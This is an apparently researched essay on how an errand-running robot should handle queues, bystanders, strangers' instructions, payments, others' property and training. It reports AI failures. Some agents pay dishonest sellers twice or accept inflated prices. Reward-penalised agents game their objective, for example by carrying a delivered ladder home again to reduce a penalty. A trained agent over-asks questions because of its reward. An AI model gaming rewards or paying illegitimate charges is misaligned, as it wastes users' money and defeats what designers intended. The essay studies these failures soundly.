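People still stop to stare at humanoids. One halted pedestrians in Manhattan in late October, according to CBS News' *Video shows humanoid AI robot roaming NYC streets* (2026). On a narrow pavement, even a small crowd pushes people into the road, so a robot that draws one there should move on or step aside somewhere wider. It should also leave more room than a person would, because it may fall. It needs still more room when carrying the ladder, because the far end swings out whenever the robot turns.

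Queues are hard for a machine to recognise because people bunch up, leave gaps, and stand near the counter without wanting anything. Nakauchi and Simmons (2002), in *A Social Robot that Stands in Line*, built a robot that used stereo cameras to find a line of people and then joined it. They modelled the line using personal space, the area around the body that people like others to stay out of. Spacing helps show both who is queueing and how close the robot may stand to the last person. The Stanford coffee robot instead waited at a fixed series of positions, which works only if the queue forms where the designers expected.

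The robot still has to be fair to others after it joins the end of the line. If it reaches the counter and has to message the user, it should let the next customer go ahead while it waits for a reply. If somebody in a hurry asks to go first, the robot shouldn't simply let them in ahead of it, because everyone behind it would also wait longer without having been asked. It can swap places with the person instead, which takes only the user's time.

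A robot shouldn't always give way in a queue just because it doesn't mind waiting, since its user may mind a great deal. If it let every human past, it could still be at the back when the shop closed, with the user's six guests due at seven. The robot is holding the user's place, and the user is as entitled to one as anybody else. The robot's patience is a bigger problem when it lets the robot get ahead of people, since it could stand outside a bakery from four in the morning and buy the last of whatever is scarce. A shop can make a rule about that. Until it does, one place for one errand seems fair, and the robot shouldn't hold places for other robots or for people who turn up later.

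### Asking bystanders for help

CoBot, a wheeled robot at Carnegie Mellon University, could find its way around an office building but couldn't press lift buttons because it had no arms. Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, worked out whom it should ask for help. They first surveyed 50 people, who each answered 100 questions about when a robot should ask for help and when they would agree to give it.

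When one person was in a nearby office and somebody else might be at the lift, participants told the robot to check the lift first 60% of the time. Helping takes almost no extra effort for somebody already pressing the button. When the robot needed someone to make coffee, participants told it to check the kitchen first 80% of the time. Most participants would walk up to 15 metres to help, and how often and how recently the robot had asked them significantly affected whether they would agree.

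They also disliked being called over unnecessarily. If they walked to the lift and nobody else was there, 69% would help again within eight hours, compared with 47% if somebody else had turned up in the meantime.

CoBot's method follows from these answers. It goes to the lift and asks anyone there for help. If nobody comes, it picks an office by weighing the distance, the chance that the person is in and free, how often it has asked them lately, and the chance that the walk is unnecessary. The waiting time comes from a standard puzzle about whether to rent skis or buy them. If fetching somebody would take three minutes, the robot waits three minutes first. At worst it takes six minutes, twice as long as if it had gone straight to the offices, and often it disturbs nobody. In a simulation, waiting halved the number of office visits on a floor where someone used the lift every five minutes,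 and cut it by 20% on a floor where someone came every ten minutes.

At first, the real robot waited an average of only a minute for help over 66 trips between floors, because curious people were following it around. Once the novelty had worn off, it waited an average of 190 seconds at the lift before going to look for help. Studies of new robots therefore probably overstate how readily people would help a familiar one.

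On the dinner errand, the robot may struggle to open a heavy shop door while carrying a hot dish. It should wait for a customer who is already leaving rather than call the fishmonger out from behind the counter. It should ask for help with the door only once and treat silence as a refusal.

The CoBot survey provides little evidence of how often strangers will tolerate such requests, because office workers share a building with the robot and may use it themselves. A passer-by gets no benefit and may meet robots from ten different households in one afternoon. Even if each robot asks only once, the requests could add up to a nuisance that no single robot would detect.

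*From Agent Autonomy to Casual Collaboration* (2024), a design study of city robots that prompt passers-by for help, holds that robots in public spaces will inevitably meet situations they can't handle. That is probably right for now. But a company that relies on free help from strangers shifts part of its work onto people who never agreed to do it. If the robot can't open the fishmonger's door, it should choose a shop with an automatic door rather than ask the same customers for help every Thursday.

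### When people help too readily

The opposite worry is that people will help a robot when they shouldn't. *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with a small wheeled robot at the locked doors of two Harvard student dormitories. As people approached, the robot asked, "Would you let me in?" If they walked on, it added, "Please!" A hidden operator controlled the robot and could see and hear through it. In some trials, the researchers put a box of cookies on top and disguised it as a delivery robot from an invented company, Robot Grub. The experiment had 72 trials and 108 participants.

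| Trials in which people helped | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot asking to enter | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| "Delivery" robot asking to enter | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |
| Plain robot asking to leave | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |

Giving the robot a box of cookies and a logo raised the share of individuals who let it in from 19% to 76%. In 15 trials somebody mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those they helped it anyway. A member of one group asked, "Do you have swipe?", meaning an access card. The robot ignored the question and repeated its request, and the group let it in. According to Harvard SEAS's *automaton we trust*, only one person considered whether the robot was authorised to enter.

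The samples were small, nearly all the participants were young, and a talking robot at the door was a novelty in 2016. The results might differ on a street where robots are common and one has already stolen something. But the effect of the disguise is too large to dismiss, and this finding matters most for errands.

A robot shouldn't enter a building just because someone holds the door open, since that person may have no right to let it in. It should also describe its errand accurately. It can say "I'm making a delivery" when it is bringing back the ladder, but not when it has come to ask whether the neighbour has seen the cat.

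The count of people who helped also leaves out how the request affected the others. One person backed away and used a different entrance about 20 metres off. Another froze, shouted for the security guard and ran to him. A robot that measured its success by how many doors opened would miss these reactions. For the same reason, an errand robot shouldn't copy the "Please!". Once someone has heard the request and walked on, asking again only makes refusing more awkward.

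### Saying what it is, and recording little

The robot should say that it is a robot whenever somebody asks or could mistake it for a person, as they might with a humanoid in a coat or a robot's voice on the phone. It should also say whether a human is controlling or watching it, since technicians often control or watch today's household robots. In the dormitory study, 23 of the 38 people who thought a human was operating the robot spoke to it, compared with 16 of the 49 who thought it was acting by itself. Booth and colleagues can't say which came first, because people may have guessed that there was an operator after the robot answered them. Either way, people seem to care whether a human is operating the robot.

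The robot should be more careful about revealing whom it serves. It can tell the fishmonger, "I'm buying dinner for a family nearby", which is honest and sufficient. The family's name and address would be useful to a burglar, especially if the robot also said when they would be out. But if the robot runs over someone's foot, that person needs to be able to find whoever is responsible. Cars have number plates that let the police trace the owner without identifying them to most passers-by. A visible number on the robot, with a phone line that somebody answers, would work the same way.

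The robot needs cameras to walk down a street, but it can delete most images as soon as it has used them to avoid a pram or find the end of the queue. It does need evidence of what it bought and on what terms, and here the user's interests conflict with the fishmonger's. A recording of the conversation about nuts would be the best proof of what the fishmonger said, but it would also pick up the customers behind, and in some places it would be illegal without consent. A written note of the answer and the time is weaker evidence, but it should be enough for a fish pie. For the price, the robot can photograph the board with nobody in the picture.

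If a stranger asks the robot to stop recording them, it should stop if it can do so safely. If it needs the camera to walk, it should say so and explain that it isn't keeping the pictures.

### Whose words count?

Under both Anthropic's constitution and agency law, the robot doesn't have to do what a stranger tells it, so it should treat a stranger's request as information. If a stranger says "Take the back road, the high street is shut", that may be worth acting on because it helps the robot do what the user already wanted.

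A stranger's words can carry more weight when they concern somebody's safety, when the law backs them, or when the stranger controls the place where the robot is standing.

| Speaker | Has force | Is only information |
|---|---|---|
| Shop assistant | "Please wait outside." | "Everybody's having the oysters today." |
| Police officer | "Stop there." | "Your family would want the salmon." |
| Child | "You're standing on my foot!" | "Can you buy me an ice cream?" |
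| Person who claims to know the user | "That pie has nuts in it." | "They said I could have the ladder." |

The **shop assistant** has authority over the shop but not over the errand. The robot has to leave when told to, even if the assistant is being unreasonable and the pie is already on the counter, but it doesn't have to buy anything. If the assistant says "robots have to pay $5 to come in", that is a condition of entry, and the robot can pay if the fee is within its spending limit or go elsewhere.

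The robot can't easily judge whether a **police officer** is genuine or whether the demand is lawful. A uniform is more convincing than the Robot Grub logo, but it can also be faked. If the officer were an impostor, stopping, stepping back or putting the ladder down would do little harm, so the robot should do these things at once. Unlocking the user's house or handing over the payment card would do a lot of harm, so the robot should instead stay where it is, offer no resistance, and contact the user or the police station. It shouldn't delete anything the officer has asked to see, even images it would normally discard a minute later.

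Some officers may soon be machines too. *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* (Popa, 2026) describes 15 humanoids that started directing traffic in Hangzhou in May, while human officers still handle enforcement. An errand robot should obey such a machine at a crossing for the same reason it obeys a traffic light. If the machine asks for the errand robot's video, the errand robot should wait for a human officer.

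A child can't authorise a purchase or agree to much on anyone's behalf, but a child's "stop" counts as much as an adult's. The robot should stop first and work out afterwards whether it was a game. If a lost child asks for help, the robot should take the request seriously because the child's safety is at stake, but a robot leading a child away would frighten a parent who saw it. The robot should stay nearby, keep some distance, and call the shop staff or the emergency services.

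A stranger who claims to **know the user** may well be telling the truth. If a woman outside the shop says she is the user's sister and dinner has moved to her house, the robot can ask the user, "A woman who says she's your sister says dinner is at hers. Is that right?" Until the user replies, it should carry on with the original plan. It shouldn't confirm the user's name, address or whereabouts, since an impostor might be looking for that information. It can be less strict about claims that only make it more careful. If she says a guest has stopped eating shellfish, avoiding shellfish would do little harm even if she's wrong.

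Teenagers will discover that they can make the robot stand still by shouting "stop". A robot that ignored them after the third time might also ignore someone who meant it. It should stop each time, then move away from the group and tell the user why it's late. If somebody kicks it, as one of Booth's participants did, it should back off. Unlike a person, the robot has no right of self-defence, because it is property, and avoiding a repair bill doesn't justify hurting someone.

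### Sellers who charge twice

A robot can keep to a budget and still lose the user's money to a dishonest stranger. In the Agent Money Benchmark, Chen and colleagues gave 12 models 80 payment tasks each, 26 of them mainly about dishonest sellers. The models succeeded in 205 of 312 runs (66%) on those 26 tasks, compared with 94% on tasks where the main challenge was a budget.

Two simple tricks accounted for most of the dishonest charges the agents accepted. Sellers asked the agents to pay again for data they had already bought, and the agents paid in 52 of 108 encounters. Sellers also quoted more than their own listed price, and the agents accepted in 60 of 343. The agents could have caught the first trick by checking their receipts and the second by checking the price list.

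Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. The three models that made no payment or budget errors passed 79 of their 80 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine repeat charges it met, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. Sonnet had passed every budget task, so a model can stay within a budget without checking what each payment is for. A payment cap has the same weakness. If the robot buys a $50 tart and pays for it twice, it has spent $100, which a payment system with a $110 limit would allow.

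Paying a seller twice can cost less than refusing. In one case, Opus and Sonnet had each made 12 purchases at a tenth of a cent when a seller asked them to pay again for a company filing. Opus refused and bought the filing from another seller for a full cent. Sonnet paid the extra tenth of a cent and spent less overall, but was marked as failing the task. That seems harsh for a single purchase, but it makes more sense for a robot that shops every week, because a seller who learns that robots pay twice will keep charging them twice.

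### From data sellers to a market stall

A robot will probably make the same mistakes. If a model pays twice even though its own records show the first payment, it's unlikely to do better when a busy stallholder says, "You haven't paid for that yet."

The successes are weaker evidence. The purchases cost fractions of a cent, each model tried each task only once, and the benchmark's developer, BlockRun, also runs the service through which the models were tested. The sellers were simulated, and no one was waiting in a queue behind the agent. Many real stalls also have no price list. A second fish pie might be what the user wants if two more guests are coming, whereas a second copy of a data file is worthless. A robot that accuses an honest fishmonger of cheating may also spoil a relationship the family has had for years, a risk the agent doesn't face when it suspects a simulated seller.

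Less obvious cheating is hard to detect. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) simulated sellers who were who they claimed to be and delivered the goods, but charged 15% to 70% more than they had quoted. Its detectors flagged only 3% of these cases. Honest prices also change, and 14.6% of honest purchases in the simulation cost over 15% more than the quote. Detectors that would have caught the dishonest sellers would also have stopped about a fifth of the legitimate payments.

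A person could check the doubtful payments, but in their data one human review cost about $1, or 143 times the median payment of $0.007. That is far too much for a data file but reasonable for a $90 pie. At a stall, the robot can also ask, "The price on the board is $90. Why is it $104?" There may be a good reason, such as a deposit on the dish.

No detector in the benchmark could identify a seller who charged full price and delivered a cheaper version. The robot has an advantage over the software because it can look at the pie before paying, though it can't see what fish is under the pastry.

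A user can end up paying twice even when the seller is honest. In the same simulated traffic, a fifth of payments failed, agents retried 70% of those, and 65% of the retries resulted in a second payment. In a shop, this could happen when the card reader shows an error and the fishmonger says, "Try it again." Before retrying, the robot should check whether the money has already left the account.

The robot should be fair to the seller too. If the fishmonger keys in $9 for a $90 pie, the robot should point out the mistake, even though staying quiet would save the user $81. If the fishmonger asks how much the robot has to spend, it can decline to say, but it would be lying if it said "I've only got $80." It should also agree on the price before it presents a mandate showing a $110 limit, because otherwise the seller may charge the full $110.

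### A discount, a tip and a collecting tin

Suppose the fishmonger offers the robot the $140 seafood dinner for $85. The price is under the robot's $91 limit for dishes the household hasn't bought before, and $5 less than the usual pie. No spending rule forbids the purchase, but nobody has explained the discount.

A fish seller may offer a discount for an innocent reason, such as a cancelled order or the shop closing early, but the fish may also be old. The robot should ask why the price is lower, then look for something that supports the answer, such as today's date on the label. It should also check whether the offer is on the board for everybody and whether it comes with conditions. A discount that depends on paying into a different account isn't worth discussing, since the Agent Money Benchmark also used sellers with lookalike accounts as a trap.

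If the fishmonger gives a vague answer, such as "it's just a good price, love", a rough calculation favours the pie. Buying the seafood would save $5, and the user might value it $10 more than the pie, for a gain of at most $15. If bad shellfish for six would cost the user $500 in ruined plans and sick guests, the robot should refuse the seafood when the chance of that is above 3%, and a vague answer doesn't justify a lower estimate. A discount on the usual pie from the usual shop would need less explanation, but the robot should still ask when the fishmonger made it.

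Next, the card reader shows tip options of 15%, 20% and 25%. The robot's existing rule is to tip where the household normally does. This household doesn't tip the fishmonger, so the robot presses "no tip", even with the fishmonger watching. People often tip in that situation because they are embarrassed, but the robot doesn't have that reason to spend the user's money. A compulsory service charge on the price list is part of the price, not a tip.

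A tip is harder to refuse when a stranger has helped the robot. Say a man helps it lift the ladder over a kerb and then asks for $5. The robot asked for the help, so his request is reasonable, but nothing the user said covers paying him. The robot should have said beforehand, "I can't pay you, but could you give me a hand?" If it forgot, it should apologise and offer to pass his request on to the user. Users who expect this could give the robot a small allowance, perhaps $10 a month, for tips and thanks.

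Outside the shop, a collector for the local hospice holds out a tin and tells the robot that the family always gives. That may be true, but the request still fails the agency-law test, because a donation isn't necessary or incidental to buying dinner and the collector can't authorize one for the user. Past donations don't authorize one either, because they show only that the user likes to give to the hospice, and people generally choose for themselves when to give. The same applies to rounding a $102.50 bill up to $103 for charity at the till.

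If a charity collector asks for fifty cents, the robot should say that it can't give on the family's behalf, offer to let them know, and do so after the meeting: "The hospice was collecting outside the fishmonger's. I didn't give anything." The robot may well spend more than that on a carrier bag without asking, but only because the bag helps to get dinner home. Refusing such a small amount may seem ridiculous, and the neighbours might think the family mean. If the user minds how it looks, they can let the monthly allowance cover donations too.

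## What may the robot touch, enter, move or borrow?

The dinner is paid for, but the robot still has to return the neighbour's ladder from the garage. It has to work out which of the two ladders is the neighbour's, whether it may open the side gate, and where to leave the ladder while the neighbour is out. The evidence comes from laboratory robots, simulated homes and very simple computer worlds. The applicable law is mostly ordinary property law, which courts developed for people.

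### Learning from "that's mine"

*That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) describes a system that let Baxter, a two-armed research robot, learn who owns what and which rules follow from that. The system stored rules, such as "don't throw away anything that somebody owns", and exceptions for particular objects. It also stored the probability that each person owned each object. The probabilities for one object could add up to more than one, because people share things.

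If a robot reaches for a mug and somebody says, "Don't, that's Casey's!", the robot can learn that the mug is Casey's, that it mustn't pick the mug up, and that the same rule may apply to Casey's other things. A Baxter robot could learn a rule from a direct instruction, or work one out from several corrections by looking for a rule that covered the forbidden objects and as few of the permitted ones as possible.

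To predict the owner of an unclaimed object, the system compared its position, its colour and the time each person last handled it with those of objects people had already claimed. It also used Bayes' rule to reason backwards from a ban:

> P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) × P(owned) ÷ P(forbidden)

For example, suppose the robot thinks there is a 40% chance that the wooden ladder is the neighbour's. It starts to take the ladder to the tip, and the user stops it. The user would certainly stop it if the ladder were the neighbour's, but only 25% of the time if the ladder were their own. The chance that the ladder is the neighbour's therefore rises to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25), or about 73%.

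Tan and colleagues tested the system in a simulation with 20 blocks. Three people owned five each, and the other five had no owner. When the system knew the owners and the permissions for every block, its rules were right 99.5% of the time. With permissions for only a quarter of the blocks, they were right 78.7% of the time, while a robot that assumed everything was allowed would have been right 58.3% of the time. After learning about half the blocks, the system predicted the ownership of the rest with about 90% accuracy. When it was told to throw away everything except what the rules protected, it made 6.3 mistakes on average, while a robot that assumed no limits would have made 15.

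The simulation made it fairly easy to predict who owned each block, because each person's blocks were close together and owners handled their blocks 100 times as often as other people did. A robot would have neither clue with two ladders leaning against the same garage wall. The system also assumed that any action was allowed unless someone had forbidden it. That works on a laboratory table when the owner is there to object, but it is a bad default in a garden when nobody is there.

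In a video demonstration, the Baxter robot refused one person's order to throw away another person's object, then obeyed when the person giving the order claimed to be the object's only owner. An errand robot that accepted such claims would give the ladder to any passer-by who said "that's mine".

### A borrower looks like an owner

Newer systems learn who owns what mainly by watching people. Huber, Hammele and Pirk (2026), in *COOL*, had a four-legged Spot robot record who handled which objects in an office. A language model then decided whether each object belonged to one person, was shared, or had no clear owner. Drinking from a mug counted as stronger evidence of ownership than standing near it. In five kinds of navigation task, some of which involved finding a particular person's belongings, the robot succeeded in at least nine of ten runs. On three hours of sitcom footage, the system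 answered 84% of 30 ownership questions correctly, but 50% when the researchers made it mix up people's identities.

A robot that inferred ownership from watching who uses things would probably think the neighbour's ladder belonged to the user's family. It lives in their house and has only seen them climb the ladder, and the longer they keep it, the stronger this misleading evidence becomes.

*Whose Is This?* (Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a system can identify the owners of objects when people borrow things, using 34 objects and a week of activity in a simulated family home. Naming the most frequent user as the owner was correct for every object that only its owner used, 73% of those that others sometimes borrowed, and 11% of those the family shared. The researchers' own system, which also used each person's role in the family and asked questions when it was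 unsure, correctly identified the owners of 98.8% of objects.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the system asked about 28 questions to sort out 34 objects. Without questions, its accuracy was 57.4%, lower than the 64.7% from naming the most frequent user. The language model was GPT-4o, and a current one might need fewer questions. But the result suggests that for borrowed things, asking someone who knows is more useful than watching for a week.

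With two ladders, one question to the user is enough. If the robot still doesn't know, it should leave both ladders where they are.

Watching people also raises a privacy problem. Huber and colleagues got consent from everyone their robot observed, because the stored data could be used to re-identify them. An errand robot can't reasonably watch the neighbour's garden for a month to learn which ladder they use.

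Knowing who owns something helps only if the robot realises that ownership matters to its task. *NormAct* (2026) tests this by giving a model an ordinary goal and a view of a scene without mentioning the relevant social norm. Its eleven kinds of task include staying out of private rooms, respecting belongings and returning shared objects. *IS-Bench* (2025) found a similar problem with household hazards. GPT-4o completed 81.3% of tasks but only 33.8% safely. The main difficulty was noticing risks, since agents did much better when told exactly what to avoid. GPT-4o is an old model and hazards differ from property, but having the robot run through a short checklist before passing through any gate would be an easy precaution.

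### Penalising lost options

Nobody can list everything in a neighbour's garden that the robot shouldn't break. Researchers therefore looked for a general way to discourage side effects, which are changes the robot makes that the errand didn't call for. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the robot's reward:

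> total reward = task reward − β × loss of options

The loss of options is how much less reachable the robot's action has made each possible state of the world, averaged over all those states. β (beta) sets how much weight this loss gets.

Suppose the garden has ten possible future states, and the tulips are standing in four of them. Trampling the tulips makes those four unreachable, so the loss is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4. The penalty is β times the loss, and cutting across the flowerbed saves time worth 2 points. If β is 10, the penalty is 4 and the robot walks round. If β is 4, the penalty is 1.6 and the robot tramples the tulips, so the designer has to choose β carefully.

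The designer also has to decide what to compare the robot's action with:

- **The world when the robot started.** This gives the robot a reason to stop anyone from changing things. In one test world, such an agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it. At home, it might guard the fish pie from the guests.
- **The world if the robot had done nothing all day.** In that world, the ladder is still in the garage. The robot could deliver it, collect the reward, and then carry it home again to reduce the penalty.
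- **The world if the robot had paused just before this action.** This avoids both problems, provided that the robot also looks ahead to delayed effects. An open gate does no harm until the dog gets out.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure changes in the robot's ability to achieve a set of other goals:

> penalty = sum over the goals of | value achievable after acting − value achievable after waiting |

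The penalty depends on how much an action changes the robot's ability to achieve a set of goals, and it counts gains as well as losses. Copying the neighbour's key would damage nothing, but the robot would incur a penalty because it could then do more than before. The method divides the penalty by a scaling factor and subtracts it from the robot's reward. The goals can be random, and as few as five were enough to produce cautious behaviour in small grid worlds.

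Penalties of this kind can block changes that people want. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a test in which a toy train needed a new battery to keep running. Krakovna and colleagues' penalty counted using up the battery as a side effect, so when the instructions didn't mention the train, the robot let the train stop.

Such penalties can also miss wrongs that leave no trace. The neighbour would be right to object if the robot walked through their unlocked house, or took their wheelbarrow for ten minutes and put it back, even though nearly everything that was possible before would still be possible afterwards.

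### What an intact flowerbed reveals

Shah and colleagues' own method starts from the fact that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a spotless carpet beside a paved path. If people could have crossed the carpet and plainly never did, a robot should keep off it too. The method asks how likely the present scene would be if people had particular wants:

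> P(scene today | wants) = sum over possible pasts of P(a past that ends in this scene | wants)

Suppose people have carried things past the neighbour's flowerbed ten times and it is still intact. If they didn't care about it, it would have an 80% chance of surviving each trip, and a 0.8¹⁰ chance, or about 11%, of surviving all ten. If they did care, the chance would be 99% per trip, or about 90% over all ten. A robot that initially treated both possibilities as equally likely should now be about 89% sure that people want the flowerbed left alone. It then adds this inferred preference to its instructions, with a weight the designer chooses.

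This solved the battery problem. One battery was missing and the train was still running, so the robot inferred that people wanted the train to run.

The method failed when a vase stood far from any route that the simulated person, Alice, would have taken. She had never had a chance to break it, so the intact vase was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot walked straight through it. When the robot was unsure where Alice had started, it considered routes that would have taken her past the vase, and it went round the vase. A robot using Krakovna and colleagues' penalty also avoided the vase.

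A robot with a ladder would often be in this position. People walk under a hanging basket every day without touching it, but the end of a ladder could knock it down. The robot should therefore generally try to avoid breaking things, and not rely only on what it can infer from the garden.

It could also infer too much. In another test, the robot saw apples in a basket and started picking more, as the researchers intended. Shah and colleagues doubt that this is always desirable. A neighbour who has picked half the apples on a tree hasn't asked the robot to pick the rest.

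These experiments used tiny worlds whose workings the robot already knew. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to simulated moving bodies, which are still much simpler than a real garden. For now, the idea is mainly useful as a rule of thumb. If the robot finds a gate shut and has permission to go through, it should shut the gate behind it.

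### Permission to enter

In the United States, Britain and other common-law countries, an open shop gives the public implied permission to come in and do business. The permission covers the shop floor but not the stockroom, and the owner can attach conditions or withdraw it. If the owner tells a visitor to leave, the visitor has a reasonable time to do so and is trespassing after that. Discrimination laws limit a shop's freedom to turn away people, not robots, but turning away a robot that shops for a disabled user might raise a harder question.

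Several airlines have banned humanoid robots. CultureMap Dallas' *American and Southwest airlines ban humanoid robots as passengers* (2026) reports that both airlines acted after two incidents in which humanlike robots joined the passengers. Delta and United have similar bans. CBS News' *Airlines are banning humanoid robots from flights. Why?* reports that the bans also cover checked luggage. Delta's reason is battery safety, according to the headline of 95.5 WSB's *Delta bans humanoid robots from flights due to battery safety concerns* (2026). United's definition includes remote-controlled machines, according to TechSpot's *United and Delta join growing airline ban on humanoid and animal-like robots*, so a robot with a human operator would still not be allowed on board.

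A well-behaved robot can therefore still be unwelcome because of what it is made of. It should check a shop's policy before setting out.

By custom, a visitor to a private house may walk up the front path, knock, wait briefly and leave. The US Supreme Court described this permission in *Florida v. Jardines* (2013) and ruled that police had exceeded it by bringing a drug-sniffing dog to the porch. The case was about police searches, but it suggests that a visitor's equipment can matter. A robot that scanned the house while it waited might also exceed the permission.

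Permission to use the front path doesn't extend to the back garden. The robot may open a front gate between the pavement and the door, but it needs the neighbour's agreement to open a side gate that leads behind the house. If the neighbour wrote "just leave it round the side when you're done", the robot may open the side gate and put the ladder down, but not look for space in the shed.

Without such a message, the robot should ring the bell before it fetches the ladder, so that it doesn't carry it over for nothing. If nobody answers, the robot should leave the ladder in the garage, because on the front step it could trip somebody or be stolen. The user can ask the neighbour later where to leave it.

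### Five ways to treat somebody's property

How easily the robot can undo an action is a poor guide to whether it needs consent. Taking a neighbour's trolley for ten minutes is easier to undo than using a few inches of their tape, but many people would object more to the robot taking the trolley, because they might need it.

| What the robot does with the neighbour's property | Can the robot undo it? | Whose consent does it need? |
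|---|---|---|
| **Uses** the doorbell | Nothing to undo | Custom is enough, because the bell is there for visitors |
| **Moves** a bin that blocks the front path | Yes, by putting it back | Custom is enough for a small move, but the neighbour must agree if the object is fragile |
| **Borrows** a trolley | Mostly, though the neighbour is without it meanwhile | The neighbour's, beforehand |
| **Consumes** tape, or electricity from an outdoor socket | No, though the user can replace or pay for it | The neighbour's, beforehand |
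| **Discards** a cracked flowerpot | Usually not | The neighbour's, for that particular pot |

The errand implies more permission when the belongings are the user's own. The robot can tie the ladder with the user's rope and move their car mats out of the way. It still shouldn't throw anything out, because something that looks like rubbish may have sentimental value. If the belongings are a partner's or lodger's, the robot needs that person's consent.

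The law similarly distinguishes between slight and serious interference. In the United States, someone who briefly moves another person's property without harming it is seldom liable. Someone who treats it as their own or delivers it to the wrong person can be liable for its full value, generally even if they made an honest mistake. If the robot left the neighbour's ladder at the wrong house and it vanished, the user would probably have to pay for it. A borrower also has to take good care of what they borrow.

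### If the robot scratches the gate

The robot should stop, put the ladder somewhere safe and check that nobody is hurt. It should photograph the scratch, but not the rest of the garden, and tell the user straight away. It shouldn't try to polish the scratch out, since that could make it worse and would destroy evidence.

The robot should also tell the neighbour about the damage, even if they would never have noticed it. It could leave a note: "I'm the robot from next door. I scratched your gate with the ladder at 3:40. Please call this number." It can state these facts without asking the user, because the neighbour has a right to know who damaged their property. But it shouldn't promise that the user will pay, because it has no authority to spend the user's money on repairs.

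The neighbour would have to claim against the user or the robot's maker. The user may be responsible if they were careless, for instance by sending a robot with a faulty arm to carry a ladder, and the maker may be if a defect caused the accident. If the user told the robot to go into the garden without permission, they would probably be liable for the entry much as if they had gone in themselves. Courts have had little chance to decide who is liable when a robot chooses a bad route on its own.

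### When an emergency changes the answer

If the robot hears somebody behind the side gate calling for help, it should open the gate. The law in many places allows people to enter land or use property without consent when this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm, though they may have to pay for what they damage. In a 1910 Minnesota case, a shipowner kept a steamer tied to someone else's dock during a violent storm. The court accepted that this was reasonable but made the shipowner pay for the damage to the dock. The law is unsettled on how this rule would apply to a robot acting by itself.

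The robot may be wrong about the emergency, so it should have stronger evidence before taking more drastic action. If it opens the gate and the voice turns out to be a television, it has made a small intrusion that it can explain. Breaking down the back door needs much better evidence. If there is smoke in the kitchen, the robot should call the fire service and try to reach the neighbour rather than break in, because forcing a door could feed the fire and a robot that fell in the hallway would block the way out.

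Threats to property justify less intrusion than threats to people. If a hose is flooding the neighbour's flowerbed and the tap is beside the front path, the robot can turn it off and tell the neighbour. If the tap is behind the side gate, the robot should phone the neighbour first. If nobody answers, it should go in only if the water is about to do serious damage, such as pouring into the house.

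The permission ends with the emergency. Once the ambulance has gone, the robot should shut the gate and tell the neighbour that it went in. It shouldn't use the chance to drop off the ladder. The user's hurry doesn't count as an emergency, even with six guests due at seven.

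## How could this behaviour be trained?

The methods in this section could train a robot to stay under $110, check for nuts and keep out of the neighbour's garden by changing its model. KnowNo, by contrast, works on a model that has already finished its training, and has the robot ask when several options pass a threshold. Nobody appears to have trained a robot on an errand like the dinner, so the evidence comes from simulated homes, software agents, robot arms at tables and older versions of Anthropic's Claude.

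### Rewarding useful questions

Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, built a training task called Ask-to-Act that closely resembles the problem of the two ladders. A simulated robot hears a request such as "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table" in a home with several cups, and only the simulated user knows which one is right. Each run goes like this:

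1. The robot explores the home, seeing only what is in front of its camera.
2. At each step, it uses one of 116 ready-made skills, such as going to the counter, or asks a yes-or-no question about the object's appearance, location or size.
3. The simulated user answers, using information about the right cup that the robot doesn't have.
4. The robot picks up a cup and takes it to the table.

The robot learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries the task many times and the training makes high-scoring choices more likely. To score the choices, a language model with full information about each home lists the steps the robot should complete and the question sequences that would identify the right object. The rewards are:

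- 10 for putting the right object in the right place
- 2.5 for each intermediate step, such as picking up the right cup
- up to 1 in total for useful questions, so each earns a third of a point if the task needs three
- −0.05 for each question beyond the minimum the task needs
- −0.01 for every step

Ramrakhya and colleagues tested the robot in homes it had never seen, first on familiar kinds of request and then on harder ones that needed more questions:

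| Success rate | Familiar requests | Harder requests |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the full reward | 89.8% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o with an accurate written description of what it had explored | 61.8% | 49.2% |
| Trained to imitate about 40,000 successful runs | 48.2% | 34.1% |
| Picking a matching object at random | 37.3% | 23.7% |
| Trained without a reward for questions | 34.9% | 16.5% |
| Trained with the full reward but unable to ask | 33.7% | 22.4% |
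| GPT-4o with camera images | 25.2% | 19.8% |
| Trained with a reward only for success | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o is an old model, so the comparisons between rewards are more informative than the comparison with GPT-4o. The robot learned nothing when it was rewarded only for success, probably because it almost never completed the whole task by chance. When it was rewarded for intermediate steps but not for questions, it did no better than picking at random.

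Each extra question lowered the robot's score by only 0.06 points, including the step it took, while success added 10, so the robot gained by asking whenever a question raised its chance of success by more than about 0.6 percentage points. On familiar requests, it asked 2.6 times as many questions as it needed to. This does no harm with a simulated user, but a person in a meeting would soon stop answering. Ramrakhya and colleagues also trained robots that could ask up to four extra questions without a penalty. These robots succeeded more often but asked more questions.

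The harder requests were the same kind of task as those in training but might, for example, require the robot to choose among four objects instead of two. Its success rate was about 25 points lower on these requests, so a robot that had learned to ask about two ladders might do noticeably worse in a garage with four.

Ask-to-Act also leaves out most of what makes errands difficult. In its tasks, bringing the wrong cup harms nobody, and the robot's movements always work. The robot can ask the equivalent of "Is it the wooden one?" to identify an object, but it can't ask for permission, as in "May I open the gate?"

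### Measuring what a question adds

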